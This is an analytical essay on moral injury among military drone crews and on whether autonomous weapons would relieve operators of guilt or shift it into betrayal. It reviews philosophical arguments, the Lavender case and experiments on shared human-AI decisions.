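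### What the word "injury" leaves out

Some critics think that the concept of moral injury treats a political wrong as a personal psychological problem. Lambert cites Tyler Boudreau, who served in the American occupation of Iraq and objected that the discussion concentrated on American soldiers and overlooked the people they had harmed. Boudreau thought that nobody could understand moral injury without acknowledging the "humanity of the Iraqis". He linked his own distress to his government's policy and to a public that valued Iraqi lives less than American ones. On that view, therapy might ease his distress without addressing its cause.

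The usual definitions partly support this objection. A crew that wrongly kills a family has no moral injury if none of its members are troubled by it, while a sensor operator who lawfully kills an armed man may have a severe one if he cannot forgive himself. Although a high rate of moral injury shows that crews are suffering, a low rate does not show that their strikes were just.

The Dutch researcher Tine Molendijk warns against romanticising moral injury. A soldier who felt like a monster may come to see himself as a good man who suffers because he has a conscience, and may use the injury to win recognition from the organisation he served. The organisation can benefit too. Woolley suggests that moral injury could be a sign that the RAF recruits the right people, but adds that this does not excuse it from protecting them. A sceptic could answer that an air force which treats its crews' distress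 as proof of its own decency has less reason to ask whether the strikes that caused the distress were justified.

Shay preferred "injury" to "disorder" so that people would respect moral injury as they do a physical wound and not mistake it for a weakness of character. He also defined it as resulting from betrayal by those in authority, which places blame on them. Lambert thinks much of the later research neglected this betrayal by focusing on the individual, even though Litz and colleagues asked for lawyers, philosophers and sociologists to join the work. Joseph Wiinikka-Lydon argues that if betrayal by the chain of command causes the injury, repairing it must include institutional reform as well as therapy.

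This answers the complaint about politics better than the complaint about the dead. A clinician could fairly say that helping a sensor operator takes nothing away from the family the missile hit, and that investigating the strike or compensating the family is the job of other people. But research money and public attention can still go mainly to the people who fired. In the study that Congress ordered, for example, the Pentagon must assess crews and analysts but not the people who lived under their aircraft.

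## The argument that autonomous weapons would spare people this burden

A state that wants to spare its crews the guilt of killing could let machines choose the targets and fire. Some philosophers consider this a strong moral reason to develop autonomous weapons. Their critics reply that people should keep carrying the burden of killing, either because it restrains them or because a killing should weigh on somebody. Both sides mostly assume that autonomous weapons would lift the burden, but *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with drone swarms, cites research on drone crews to dispute this.

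### From safer soldiers to autonomous weapons

The argument began as a defence of remotely piloted aircraft. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed the principle of unnecessary risk, under which a state should not expose its soldiers to an avoidable risk of death. Spears, guns, tanks and aeroplanes all moved soldiers farther from harm, and Strawser thought drones did the same. He concluded that a military acting justly has a duty to replace crewed aircraft with drones if it can do so "without a significant loss of capability".

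Strawser did not extend the duty to use drones to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections in principle to such weapons were strong enough to override it. A crew in Nevada is also about as safe from death as soldiers can be, so replacing it with a machine would save few lives on its own side.

Erich Riesen replies in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that soldiers not only risk death but also suffer depression, anxiety, PTSD and guilt. Riesen therefore extends the principle to "moral, psychological, and lethal risk". Psychological risk is the danger of distress, and moral risk is the danger of becoming culpable, or deserving blame for a wrong. Riesen considers culpability bad for the person who bears it.

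Once these risks count, a crew in Nevada could be considerably safer than it is. Riesen expects autonomous weapons to reduce psychological harm because fewer people would make life-and-death decisions. Suppose an air force has 1,000 crew members and 4.3 per cent of them have symptoms of PTSD, the rate that Chappelle and colleagues found. If autonomous weapons let 200 people do the same work, the number with symptoms would fall from 43 to about 9, even at the same rate.

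Riesen expects autonomous weapons to reduce moral risk because more parties would share the blame for a machine's mistakes. An operator who used the weapon in conditions it was not built for would be to blame, but so might a company that tested it badly or an international body that set too high a limit on civilian deaths. Riesen takes this point from Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), which defends autonomous weapons on condition that they redistribute risk fairly. A weapon that protected a sensor operator's conscience by putting more villagers in danger would presumably not meet that condition.

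Riesen argues that a state ought to use an autonomous weapon it has, and has a strong reason to try to develop one if it can, but only if the weapon obeys the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system does. Riesen considers this reason strong enough to make a ban a mistake for now, but does not claim that it outweighs every objection.

The weakest step in Riesen's argument is the claim that no other feasible measure would reduce the risks as much. Steadier shifts and more staff might relieve much of the crews' distress, and Enemark's proposal to allow drone strikes only in defence of friendly troops would reduce the killing. Riesen could answer that crews would still kill and make culpable mistakes, but the case for replacing crews would then rest mainly on culpability.

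### The panel and the commander

To show that spreading culpability is good in itself, Riesen imagines a drone strike on a house that holds a senior terrorist, two other important targets and three civilians. The strike endangers nobody on the American side. The military has no reason to think the targets pose an active threat, but it will lose them if they leave. It could leave the decision to a single commander or to a secret vote by a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four senior commanders. Riesen assumes that the commander and the panel are equally likely to decide correctly, then supposes that both would wrongly order the strike.

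Riesen prefers the panel because eleven people would share the blame. One objection is that the total blame is the same either way. Riesen replies by analogy that it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100 units, because pain gets worse faster than its intensity rises. Riesen proposes that culpability also gets worse more than proportionally as one person bears more of it, but only in proportion to the number of people who share it.

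Riesen gives no formula. Suppose that the wrong decision carries 11 units of culpability, and that the badness for each person is the square of the units that person bears:

| Who decides | Units per person | Badness per person | Total badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander alone | 11 | 121 | 121 |
| Panel, blame divides equally | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Panel, each member bears a third of the commander's blame | 3.67 | 13.4 | 148 |
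| Panel, each member bears as much as the commander | 11 | 121 | 1,331 |

With the squared formula, the panel is eleven times better if its members divide the blame equally. But people who act together often don't divide the blame. If two people push a man off a cliff together, each is fully guilty of murder. The panel is better only if each member bears less than about 30 per cent of the blame the commander would have borne. That may be true of someone with one vote in eleven, but Riesen only assumes it in drawing the analogy with pain.

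The analogy between guilt and pain also fails because people can be guilty without feeling guilty, whereas pain is always felt. Sharing a decision could therefore reduce the guilt that people feel without reducing the guilt they deserve, for instance if each panel member thinks the others really decided. In a reply to a reader's comment, Riesen calls the idea that shared responsibility protects people from PTSD a hunch and says the question is empirical. Campo's interviews give the hunch little support, since sensor operators felt bad after a first kill about as often as the pilots who commanded them. But no member of a Reaper crew kills alone, so the interviews cannot show how they would have felt without anyone to share the act.

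Autonomous weapons could also concentrate culpability, because a software fault may recur in every copy. Suppose that 100 operators each wrongly kill one person and bear one unit of culpability, for a total badness of 100. If ten engineers instead share the blame equally for a fault that causes the same 100 deaths, each bears ten units. The badness of each engineer's share is 100, so the total is 1,000. On Riesen's own premise, that would be worse than leaving the decisions to the operators.

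### Haiden's case from soldiers' interests

Michael Haiden, who works on ethics at the University of Hohenheim in Germany, defends autonomous weapons in *Autonomous weapons* (Haiden and Richter, 2025). He and Richter argue that the weapons could protect soldiers' lives and their physical and mental health, and could relieve drone operators of work that leads to "lifelong trauma". They think this matters all the more because many states still draft soldiers against their will. In their view, the usual criticisms of autonomous weapons apply equally to human soldiers and the weapons they steer, and they would rather researchers reduced the drawbacks of autonomous weapons than governments banned them.

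Conscription makes the argument stronger. A volunteer who joins a Reaper squadron has at least had the chance to think about killing, even if the training never mentioned it. A conscript who has to fly an FPV drone did not choose to risk death or guilt, so the state has less excuse for imposing a burden that a machine could remove.

Advocates sometimes exaggerate the harm they want to prevent. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* lists sparing drone operators "both psychological damage and moral corrosion" among the possible benefits of autonomous weapons. It refers to "extremely high reported rates of PTSD" among these operators and cites Chappelle and colleagues, who reported a rate of 4.3 per cent. A state should still spare a few people a serious injury if it can do so without making anyone else worse off. But if only a small minority suffer lasting harm,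 the benefit is smaller and more easily outweighed by the drawbacks of autonomous weapons.

Enemark accepts that drone crews may suffer moral injury but draws almost the opposite conclusion from Riesen. If drones expose crews to moral injury, replacing troops with drones avoids less risk than its defenders suppose, and the injury may be another reason to restrain drone violence. Riesen assumes the strikes will happen and asks who or what should carry them out, while Enemark cites the crews' distress to question whether a state should carry out so many.

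### Moral injury against moral deskilling

The best-known reply from ethics is that people lose their moral judgement through lack of practice when machines take over decisions. This loss is called moral deskilling. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar weigh it against moral injury using virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses and forms. They treat both as ways a soldier's character can deteriorate.

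They ask whether autonomous weapons would reduce the risk of moral injury more effectively than similar measures, and whether using them for this purpose would be ethically desirable. Alexander reports that they find it "ethically imperative" to deploy the weapons in place of people. They are more cautious in their abstract, where they accept that the weapons could in principle release soldiers from the burden of killing but only ask whether there is a duty to use them. They end the abstract with "problematic trade-offs for the cultivation of military virtue". The paper, partly funded by the US Air Force's research office, therefore belongs somewhere between the advocates and the critics.

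The trade-off is hard to escape because the same work can build moral skill and cause moral injury. An analyst who has to judge whether a figure on a roof is armed practises her judgement every time, but one day she may get it wrong and never forgive herself. If software makes that judgement for her, she avoids the risk of that guilt but also loses the practice.

Vallor's *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) applied the idea of deskilling to soldiers. The idea came from Harry Braverman's 1974 study of how factory automation devalued craftsmen's skills. Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) develops Vallor's argument, which goes back to Aristotle's view that people become virtuous by repeated practice. A soldier who notices that an enemy is trying to surrender has to decide how to respond, and enough such decisions form a habit. If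 a weapon makes these decisions instead, experienced soldiers lose the habit and recruits never acquire it.

Güneysu expects the loss to go unnoticed. Operators would come to trust a weapon that is faster than any sniper and never gets tired, and after a run of successes they would see no point in checking its choices. Güneysu compares this with the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of sanctioned massacres, in which people lose their restraint when an authority approves the violence, killing becomes routine and the victims lose their individuality. A trusted machine could become the authority, and its reports could reduce the dead to numbers.

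Critics doubt that "deskilling" is the right description. Nigel Biggar expects soldiers who work with machines to become "differently skilled". In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, Guha and Galliott question whether the concept is appropriate and examine the consequences of using "warrior" and "soldier" as synonyms. Güneysu replies that a lower level of skill is still a loss, whatever one calls it, and that because deskilling has occurred in nursing and other civilian work, it is natural to expect it in armies.

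The civilian comparison supports the claim about skills better than the claim about virtue. A nurse who relies on monitors may become worse at judging a patient's condition by eye while caring just as much whether the patient lives. An operator might lose the ability to tell a rifle from a rake on a poor video feed and still be horrified by a mistake. Losing that skill would be dangerous, but it is a different problem from indifference.

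Güneysu's military evidence comes from Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israeli officers used Lavender, an AI system that marked people as targets, and that one source spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, checking only that the person was male. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the attacks, but its use suggests that a person can approve attacks while deciding almost nothing.

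Güneysu sees early signs of moral deskilling here, but acknowledges that more research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation in Gaza comes from AI. Deskilling is not the most likely explanation for what Abraham describes, because his report concerns the early stages of the war and skills lost through disuse would probably take longer to fade. Abraham also reports that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, so they may have kept their judgement but not been ordered to use it.

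An air force could test for deskilling directly. It could show experienced crews a set of simulated strikes, some with a child near the target or a fighter trying to surrender, and count how many of these problems they caught. For the next year, half the crews would go on choosing targets and the other half would only approve a machine's choices. If the second group then caught fewer problems than before in a similar set, without the machine's help, and the first group did not, the result would support Vallor's warning with evidence from military crews.

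### Whether somebody should bear the burden

Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, sees the attraction of Riesen's argument. If machines did the killing, fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury, and judged purely by its consequences, that would be better. But Scharre, whom Alexander quotes, thinks that "someone should bear the moral burden of war", and he asks "what sort of people would we be" if people handed that responsibility to machines.

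This objection would hold even if guilt never made anyone behave better. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz recall Claude Eatherly, an American airman who felt immense guilt over his fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima. The philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote to him, feared that technology was turning people into parts of a machine, able to do terrible things without knowing it. Eatherly's guilt did nothing for the people of Hiroshima and helped to make him a psychiatric patient, but for anyone who shares that fear, it was a sign that he still understood what he had taken part in.

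In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Haiden (2025) looks for the reasoning behind this reaction. A machine might go to great lengths to preserve life, perhaps greater than an exhausted soldier would, but it could not feel the weight of a decision to kill. In Haiden's reading, critics of autonomous weapons want someone who "has to live with their decision". Haiden does not think this proves that death by machine violates human dignity, and sees the dispute as one about how people should show their respect for conscious life, which they have to settle first.

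Scharre's demand leaves open who should bear the burden, and Riesen can accept much of that demand. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* insists that people cannot transfer responsibility for using force to machines. In Riesen's account, responsibility stays with people but passes from young soldiers to their superiors, companies and governments, where Riesen thinks it belongs. Riesen also hopes that guilt will move with the responsibility, but nothing guarantees that. An official who approved an error limit five years ago may never see a photograph of the people killed by errors within that limit.

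### Whether feeling the weight restrains force

The two sides disagree most about whether the burden of killing restrains people or only hurts them. If it makes them hesitate, hold fire or question an order, a state that removes it also removes a protection for the people on the ground. Otherwise, there is little reason to keep it except respect for the dead.

Some evidence suggests that this burden restrains people from doing harm. The 22 crew members who told Campo that they had held back out of unease may have prevented wrongful deaths, and Milgram's volunteers refused more often the closer they were to the victim. But nobody verified whether the crews had prevented any such deaths, and Milgram's volunteers were not soldiers.

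In a survey by the US Army's medical command, American soldiers in Iraq admitted to or said they had seen a number of war crimes that Dakota Digital Academy calls "staggering". The roboticist Ronald Arkin used that survey to argue that a machine need only behave better than the average soldier. A robot feels no fear, fatigue or anger over a dead friend, so it can hold its fire when in doubt. Arkin's design would block the weapon from firing unless the laws of war and the rules of engagement allowed it. Riesen adds that a state could require such a machine to use non-lethal force where doing so would be too dangerous for soldiers.

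The survey shows that soldiers' feelings often fail to restrain them, and that some feelings make their conduct worse. It cannot show how many crimes a soldier's conscience prevented, because there is no record of the shots soldiers chose not to fire. Arkin's robot would show restraint only if its makers wanted it to, and another military could make firing the default. Restraint would then depend on the consciences of the people who write and approve the software.

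American "signature strikes" show how hard it is to separate the effects of conscience from those of the system around it. In these attacks, drone crews killed people whose behaviour matched a suspicious pattern, without necessarily knowing who they were. A pilot made the final decision, and other people watched the video from elsewhere. Güneysu notes that American forces still hit weddings and other peaceful gatherings, and concludes that machines would do worse with nobody there to object. An advocate of autonomous weapons could reply that having people there to object did not prevent these strikes.

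The burden may matter more for those who decide whether to use force at all. Riesen concedes that diffused responsibility might make a drone pilot careless, but argues that it would not affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. It could still affect the commander who chooses how many weapons to send and where. At a Vienna conference in April 2024, Neil Renic predicted that operators would lose both the capacity and the inclination to question such systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life* (2024). He and other speakers also expected the weapons to lower the threshold for violence. These predictions were not based on measurements.

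Riesen answers that critics could say the same of any technology that makes war safer for one side, and that they would have to show why autonomous weapons are different. Autonomous weapons may differ from drones because a drone strike leaves someone who aimed at a particular person and might talk about it. Brandon Bryant could tell the public about the five sleeping men because he had guided the missile. If no one had guided it, the public might know only that a strike took place. But nobody has shown that testimony like Bryant's has reduced the number of strikes.

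## Whether people who field autonomous weapons would still be injured

People still have to test, launch and supervise autonomous weapons. Riesen expects them to suffer less guilt than drone crews do. Many critics of the weapons assume the same, but regret it. A few writers think the burden would move to other people or take another form. They argue from philosophy and from research on drone crews because, as Alexander concedes, no data exist on people who use autonomous weapons.

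### Moral enmeshment

Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks that people who work closely with a machine may come to feel responsible for what it does, even when it acts without them. He calls this moral enmeshment.

Alexander draws part of his argument from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that people and their tools act together as a "collective". When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour says the chimp and the stick together "reach" the banana. Alexander applies this to a marine and a rifle. The marine can't control the bullet once he has fired, and someone may step in front of it, yet he feels responsible for where it lands. A company commander likewise feels responsible for marines who make their own decisions out of sight. Alexander expects the operator of an autonomous weapon to feel much the same about its kills.

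Latour's idea describes how people and tools get things done, so it can't be used to predict who will feel guilty afterwards. If the marine and the rifle act together, the marine could just as well feel that the rifle shares the blame. He also chose the person he shot at, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon does not choose its targets. The marine's commander is a closer comparison, but a marine who murders a prisoner can take the blame himself. Since a machine cannot, its commander might feel more of the blame, or nobody might feel it.

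Alexander also points to soldiers' attachment to robots. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and genders, held something like funerals for destroyed ones, and asked repairers to fix a damaged robot without replacing its parts. A few soldiers risked their lives to protect one. These soldiers were fond of machines that kept them alive, which is very different from feeling guilty about something a machine did.

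One of the studies that Alexander cites suggests the opposite. Groom and colleagues wrote that people who steer a robot may feel that it is part of themselves, but respond to an autonomous robot much as they would to another person. If so, greater autonomy would make a weapon feel less like part of the operator and more like another person, whom the operator could blame. Devitt (2022), a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Queensland, cites a similar argument that people who work with human-like robots feel less responsible and use the robots as scapegoats.

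Alexander's best argument concerns moral luck, which is when we judge people partly for things they couldn't control. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Other people should tell him he is not to blame, but would think it strange if he felt nothing. Alexander extends the example to the owner of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, and then to the operator of an autonomous weapon. This agrees with what Campo heard from drone crews, some of whom were badly shaken by strikes that nearly killed the wrong people.

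But Williams's driver was driving the lorry himself, whereas an officer who launched a weapon six hours before it struck is more like the manager who sent the lorry out. Most people would expect the manager to feel less regret than the driver. Regret is also not moral injury unless it lasts and does damage.

### Witnesses and moral crumple zones

Devitt thinks one way AI could harm operators is by making them "extreme moral witnesses", who see a target's humanity so intensely that killing the person clashes with their own beliefs. This can happen because operators must look closely to check that a strike is lawful. The harm depends on how the military designs the system. Devitt suggests that software could assess the damage after a strike, limit how many seconds of disturbing video each person sees, or spread the video across a team.

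Taking this too far would produce operators who see nothing and feel nothing, which Devitt also counts as a failure. She wants operators to feel responsible, but no more than their part in the decision warrants, and she leaves each country to decide how much of the target's humanity operators should experience.

An operator may also become a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure and so protects the organisation behind it, as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Devitt's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software repeatedly reclassified her and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had turned down the safety settings and, a year earlier, had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining operator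 was on her phone. By Devitt's account, all the legal liability fell on her rather than on Uber.

Her military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, including the aircrew. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer. The case fits the idea less well because one of the 12 was a general and the aircraft was a crewed gunship.

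*Who is controlling whom?*, a paper on AI in security decisions, calls operators who receive an unfair share of blame "moral scapegoats". That unfairness may be the "moral price" of a system that makes better decisions overall. It would be worth accepting if the system saved enough lives, but the operators would still bear the blame.

The argument is incomplete without an explanation of how being blamed would cause moral injury. An operator who knows that the software failed may have a clear conscience but be furious with the people who blamed her. Her reaction would be closer to the sense of betrayal Shay described than to the guilt most writers on drone crews have in mind. The Uber operator, who should have been watching the road, might feel both guilty and betrayed.

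### Responsibility without control

Army chaplains in Europe and Africa discussed AI and moral injury at a September 2026 conference. Campbell (2026), in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*, reports that the training covered dissociation among FPV pilots and the danger that automated systems leave troops too little time to think about what they are doing. Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, told Campbell that moral injury could come from "nominal responsibility without genuine control", meaning that a service member might be officially responsible for a decision they did not really make.

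Suppose that software correctly identifies 98 of every 100 vehicles, and that a hurried person looking at the same picture identifies 85. The person does best to approve everything the software proposes, but then the strikes would be the same without them. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about advanced autonomous weapons. If the people who authorise attacks have no information of their own, they contribute insignificantly to the result, even though the system complies with a rule that requires a human in the loop.

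Kirkpatrick's mechanism works only if people feel responsible for what they could not control, and it is just as easy to imagine that they would not. Molendijk and colleagues, whose work *Crisis Governance at the Joints* summarises, give one reason why some would. A constant flow of information can make operators think they have more control than they do, until a sensor is jammed or reports contradict one another. They may then feel powerless just when they most need to act. Operators can also feel "tragic remorse" even though they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. If they come to think the system's criteria are unfair, they may lose trust in the organisation that made them rely on it.

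Kirkpatrick says it is an open question whether AI increases moral injury, and he wants the military to test how different systems affect the people who operate them.

### One strike with three kinds of weapon

To see what might change, imagine that a missile destroys a truck carrying rockets through a village. A man on a bicycle comes round the corner as it lands, and he dies too. The truck, the missile and the cyclist are the same in every version, but the people involved have different jobs:

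- **In the loop:** A pilot and a sensor operator choose the truck, fire the missile and guide it in.
- **On the loop:** Software finds the truck and starts a ten-second countdown. A supervisor who is watching eight drones could stop the attack, but sees only the truck and lets it go ahead.
- **Out of the loop:** That morning an officer sent a drone to attack any rocket truck on the road before sunset. Nobody is watching when it finds one.

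The table applies what is known about guilt in drone crews to people who field autonomous weapons. Its entries are inferences that nobody has tested on this group.

| Possible trigger | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Yes | Partly, by not stopping the attack | Only the kind of target, the road and the hours |
| Feeling responsible | Likely | Likely if the cyclist was visible, otherwise uncertain | Uncertain, and perhaps only for the order |
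| Seeing the dead | Yes, because the crew stays to inspect the damage | Only if the supervisor isn't already busy with another drone | Only if someone shows the officer a recording |
| Feeling betrayed by the system | Possible, if the intelligence was wrong | Likely, if the warning came too late | Likely, if testers had vouched for the weapon |
| Feeling betrayed by leaders | Possible, if they ignored a warning | Likely, if they blame the supervisor | Likely, if they hid a known fault |

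The triggers of guilt weaken from left to right, while the reasons to feel betrayed persist or grow stronger. If the inferences are right, autonomous weapons would cause less of the guilt that Litz and colleagues emphasise and could cause more of the betrayal that Shay described.

The officer's case could turn out worse than it appears in the table. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that people authorise autonomous weapons through an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Signatories would first study the weapon in simulations, slowed down or speeded up so that they could follow its behaviour. Devitt wants this because careful thought takes time that a battle doesn't allow. But if the directive allowed the attack that killed the cyclist, someone who had signed it after weeks of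 study could not blame haste, because the death would follow from a considered choice.

Research on drone crews gives some reason to think that people can feel troubled by decisions that others made. Blair and House note in Lawfare that commanders far above the aircrew authorise a strike, but that crews still do "the moral math themselves" and find the strike much harder to bear if the logic doesn't convince them. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon might likewise weigh whether the software's choice was justified.

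But those crews also carried out the strike themselves, which may matter most. Guiding the missile may be why Campo's sensor operators reacted as often as the pilots who commanded them. Neither the supervisor nor the officer in the example guides a weapon, so their position is closer to that of imagery analysts, about whom researchers know less.

Riesen is probably right that fewer people would be at risk, but each of them could face far more deaths. If one strike in 50 kills a bystander and a squadron carries out 100 strikes a year, ten crews sharing the work equally can each expect such a death about once in five years. A single supervisor responsible for all 100 strikes can expect two a year. The averages in a survey of the whole force might hide the supervisors' greater exposure.

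### What is known about software that proposes targets

Some people already approve targets proposed by software, but there is very little evidence about how this affects their consciences. The best-known are the Israeli officers who used the Lavender system. No study appears to have measured guilt or moral injury among them.

Dotan Braun, an Israeli psychiatrist who has treated soldiers, comes nearest to addressing this question. In *Moral injury in modern warfare* (2026), Braun writes that technology and fragmented chains of responsibility do not create moral injury but change how people experience it. In Braun's view, they make it harder to see who was responsible and leave people fewer chances to come to terms with an act in the company of others. These are a clinician's reflections, without patient numbers, and they concern modern warfare in general, not targeting software.

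In Radboud University's *Even with AI-controlled weapons and unmanned drones, warfare remains human work*, an interviewer asked Molendijk whether drone operators are more likely to suffer moral injury, and she answered, "We don't know yet." She thinks a precise strike with no innocent victims may be easier to live with. She also thinks people have no meaningful control when they check targets as hurriedly as some of Lavender's users did.

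Lavender's users may have had some control. At a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference, Conroy (2024; formerly Devitt) argued in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people in the loop meticulously planned and carried out some of the most shocking cases of AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars, and that the AI did exactly what they asked. If so, those people had real rather than nominal responsibility, whether or not they felt it.

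There appear to be no findings on moral injury among pilots of FPV drones that guide themselves over the last few hundred metres. The pilot still chooses the target and may still watch the drone arrive. Molendijk says that soldiers in an average firefight in Afghanistan saw only flames in the mountains, whereas an FPV pilot follows a person through goggles until the pilot is practically standing beside them. Self-guidance need not change that view. It would mainly change what the pilot can do if a child runs into view. A pilot who can still call off the attack remains responsible for it, while one who can't may have to watch helplessly, as Reaper crews sometimes do.

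### Experiments on shared decisions

Psychologists have tested how responsible people feel when they share a decision with a machine, though never with real deaths. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might be harmed. They made these decisions without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with a cautious AI. The AI's advice swayed their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they said they felt less responsible with either AI. However, an indirect measure of their sense of causing the outcome rose in the difficult cases, so their own reports may be incomplete.

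Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to watch over an autonomous delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, participants saw six possible actions, and an AI blocked none, two, four or five of them as unsafe. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People left with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, who felt about equally responsible whether they had two, four or six choices. The people with one action also made the best decisions in the earlier emergencies, while restricting the choice to two or four actions did not improve decisions.

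Someone who can only approve or reject the target on the screen is in much the same position as the people with one action left, who could also refuse but rarely did. This result supports Riesen's expectation more than Kirkpatrick's worry.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to have found the opposite. In four studies, about 1,800 participants imagined that their two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against a group of customers. It was unclear which member was at fault. Participants in the first study rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 if their teammate was an AI, and at 40.8 if it was a human. In two later studies the gap was about ten points. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as less free to choose, so they put more of the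 responsibility on the human.

The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. The cadets felt less responsible with an AI than without one, while the bank participants felt more responsible with an AI than with a human colleague. A machine may reduce people's sense of responsibility, but by less than a human partner would. If so, giving software to a lone operator would make that person feel less responsible, while replacing the sensor operator with software might make the pilot feel more responsible.

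This guess combines results from a battlefield game and a bank, and Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation limits how far it applies. If people take on responsibility because they think the machine is not free to choose, they should take on less for an autonomous weapon, which by definition selects its own targets.

Whether people follow the machine seems to depend on how well they can see for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian cadets operate a simulated remote gun while watching filmed encounters with strangers who might be armed. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on whether the cadets fired.

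In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants judged whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians, then decided whether to fire a missile. They could change their minds after hearing from an AI whose advice, unknown to them, was random, and they trusted it too much. An officer who approves a name on a list has even less to look at than these participants did.

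Human advisers can sway people as much as robot advisers can. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then asked them how many soldiers they would sacrifice to save civilians. The adviser recommended whatever kept total deaths lowest, and 30 cadets changed their answer, in almost equal proportions for the robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. People swayed this easily might later wonder whether the decision was their own.

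Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering," in which people may defer to a machine, often unconsciously, because it spares them guilt if things go wrong. If moral buffering works for years, it would protect operators, at some risk to the people they are aiming at. But the experiments measured choices and feelings during or soon after a task in which nobody died. Alexander cites the psychotherapist Edward Tick's view that troops who fight from afar may feel detached and reckon with what they did only long after they leave the service, if ever. A measure taken that early would miss such people, as it would have missed some of Lambert's helicopter pilots.

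### The comparison that would settle the matter

Researchers would have to compare three groups after strikes with the same result: people who choose and attack targets themselves, people who approve or can stop the software's choices, and people who launch weapons that nobody supervises. They should record who saw the victims, because otherwise a difference in guilt might come from watching the video rather than from the machine's role. They should also keep questioning people for years.

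The Moral Injury Outcome Scale would suit this study, because it could show whether autonomy replaces shame with broken trust. Devitt has written interview questions that would complement it, about when in a decision operators felt responsible, when they felt free to apply their own judgement, and what changed how they felt.

Getting enough cases would be hard. If each group again needs about 160 people, one strike in 50 kills a bystander, and one person is accountable for each strike, filling a single group would take about 8,000 strikes. That is more than American crews carried out in Afghanistan in the four years from January 2015. Including near misses would reduce the number of strikes needed.

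Ukraine may be the most practical place to start studying this question, because some pilots there steer FPV drones all the way to the target while others let software fly the end of the attack. Both groups fight the same enemy for the same cause and sleep in the same places. Researchers would have to check that commanders don't reserve the self-guiding drones for the most dangerous sectors or the best pilots. The results would apply only to semi-autonomous weapons, since both groups choose their targets. Researchers can't study people who field weapons that select their own targets until a military has used such weapons often enough.
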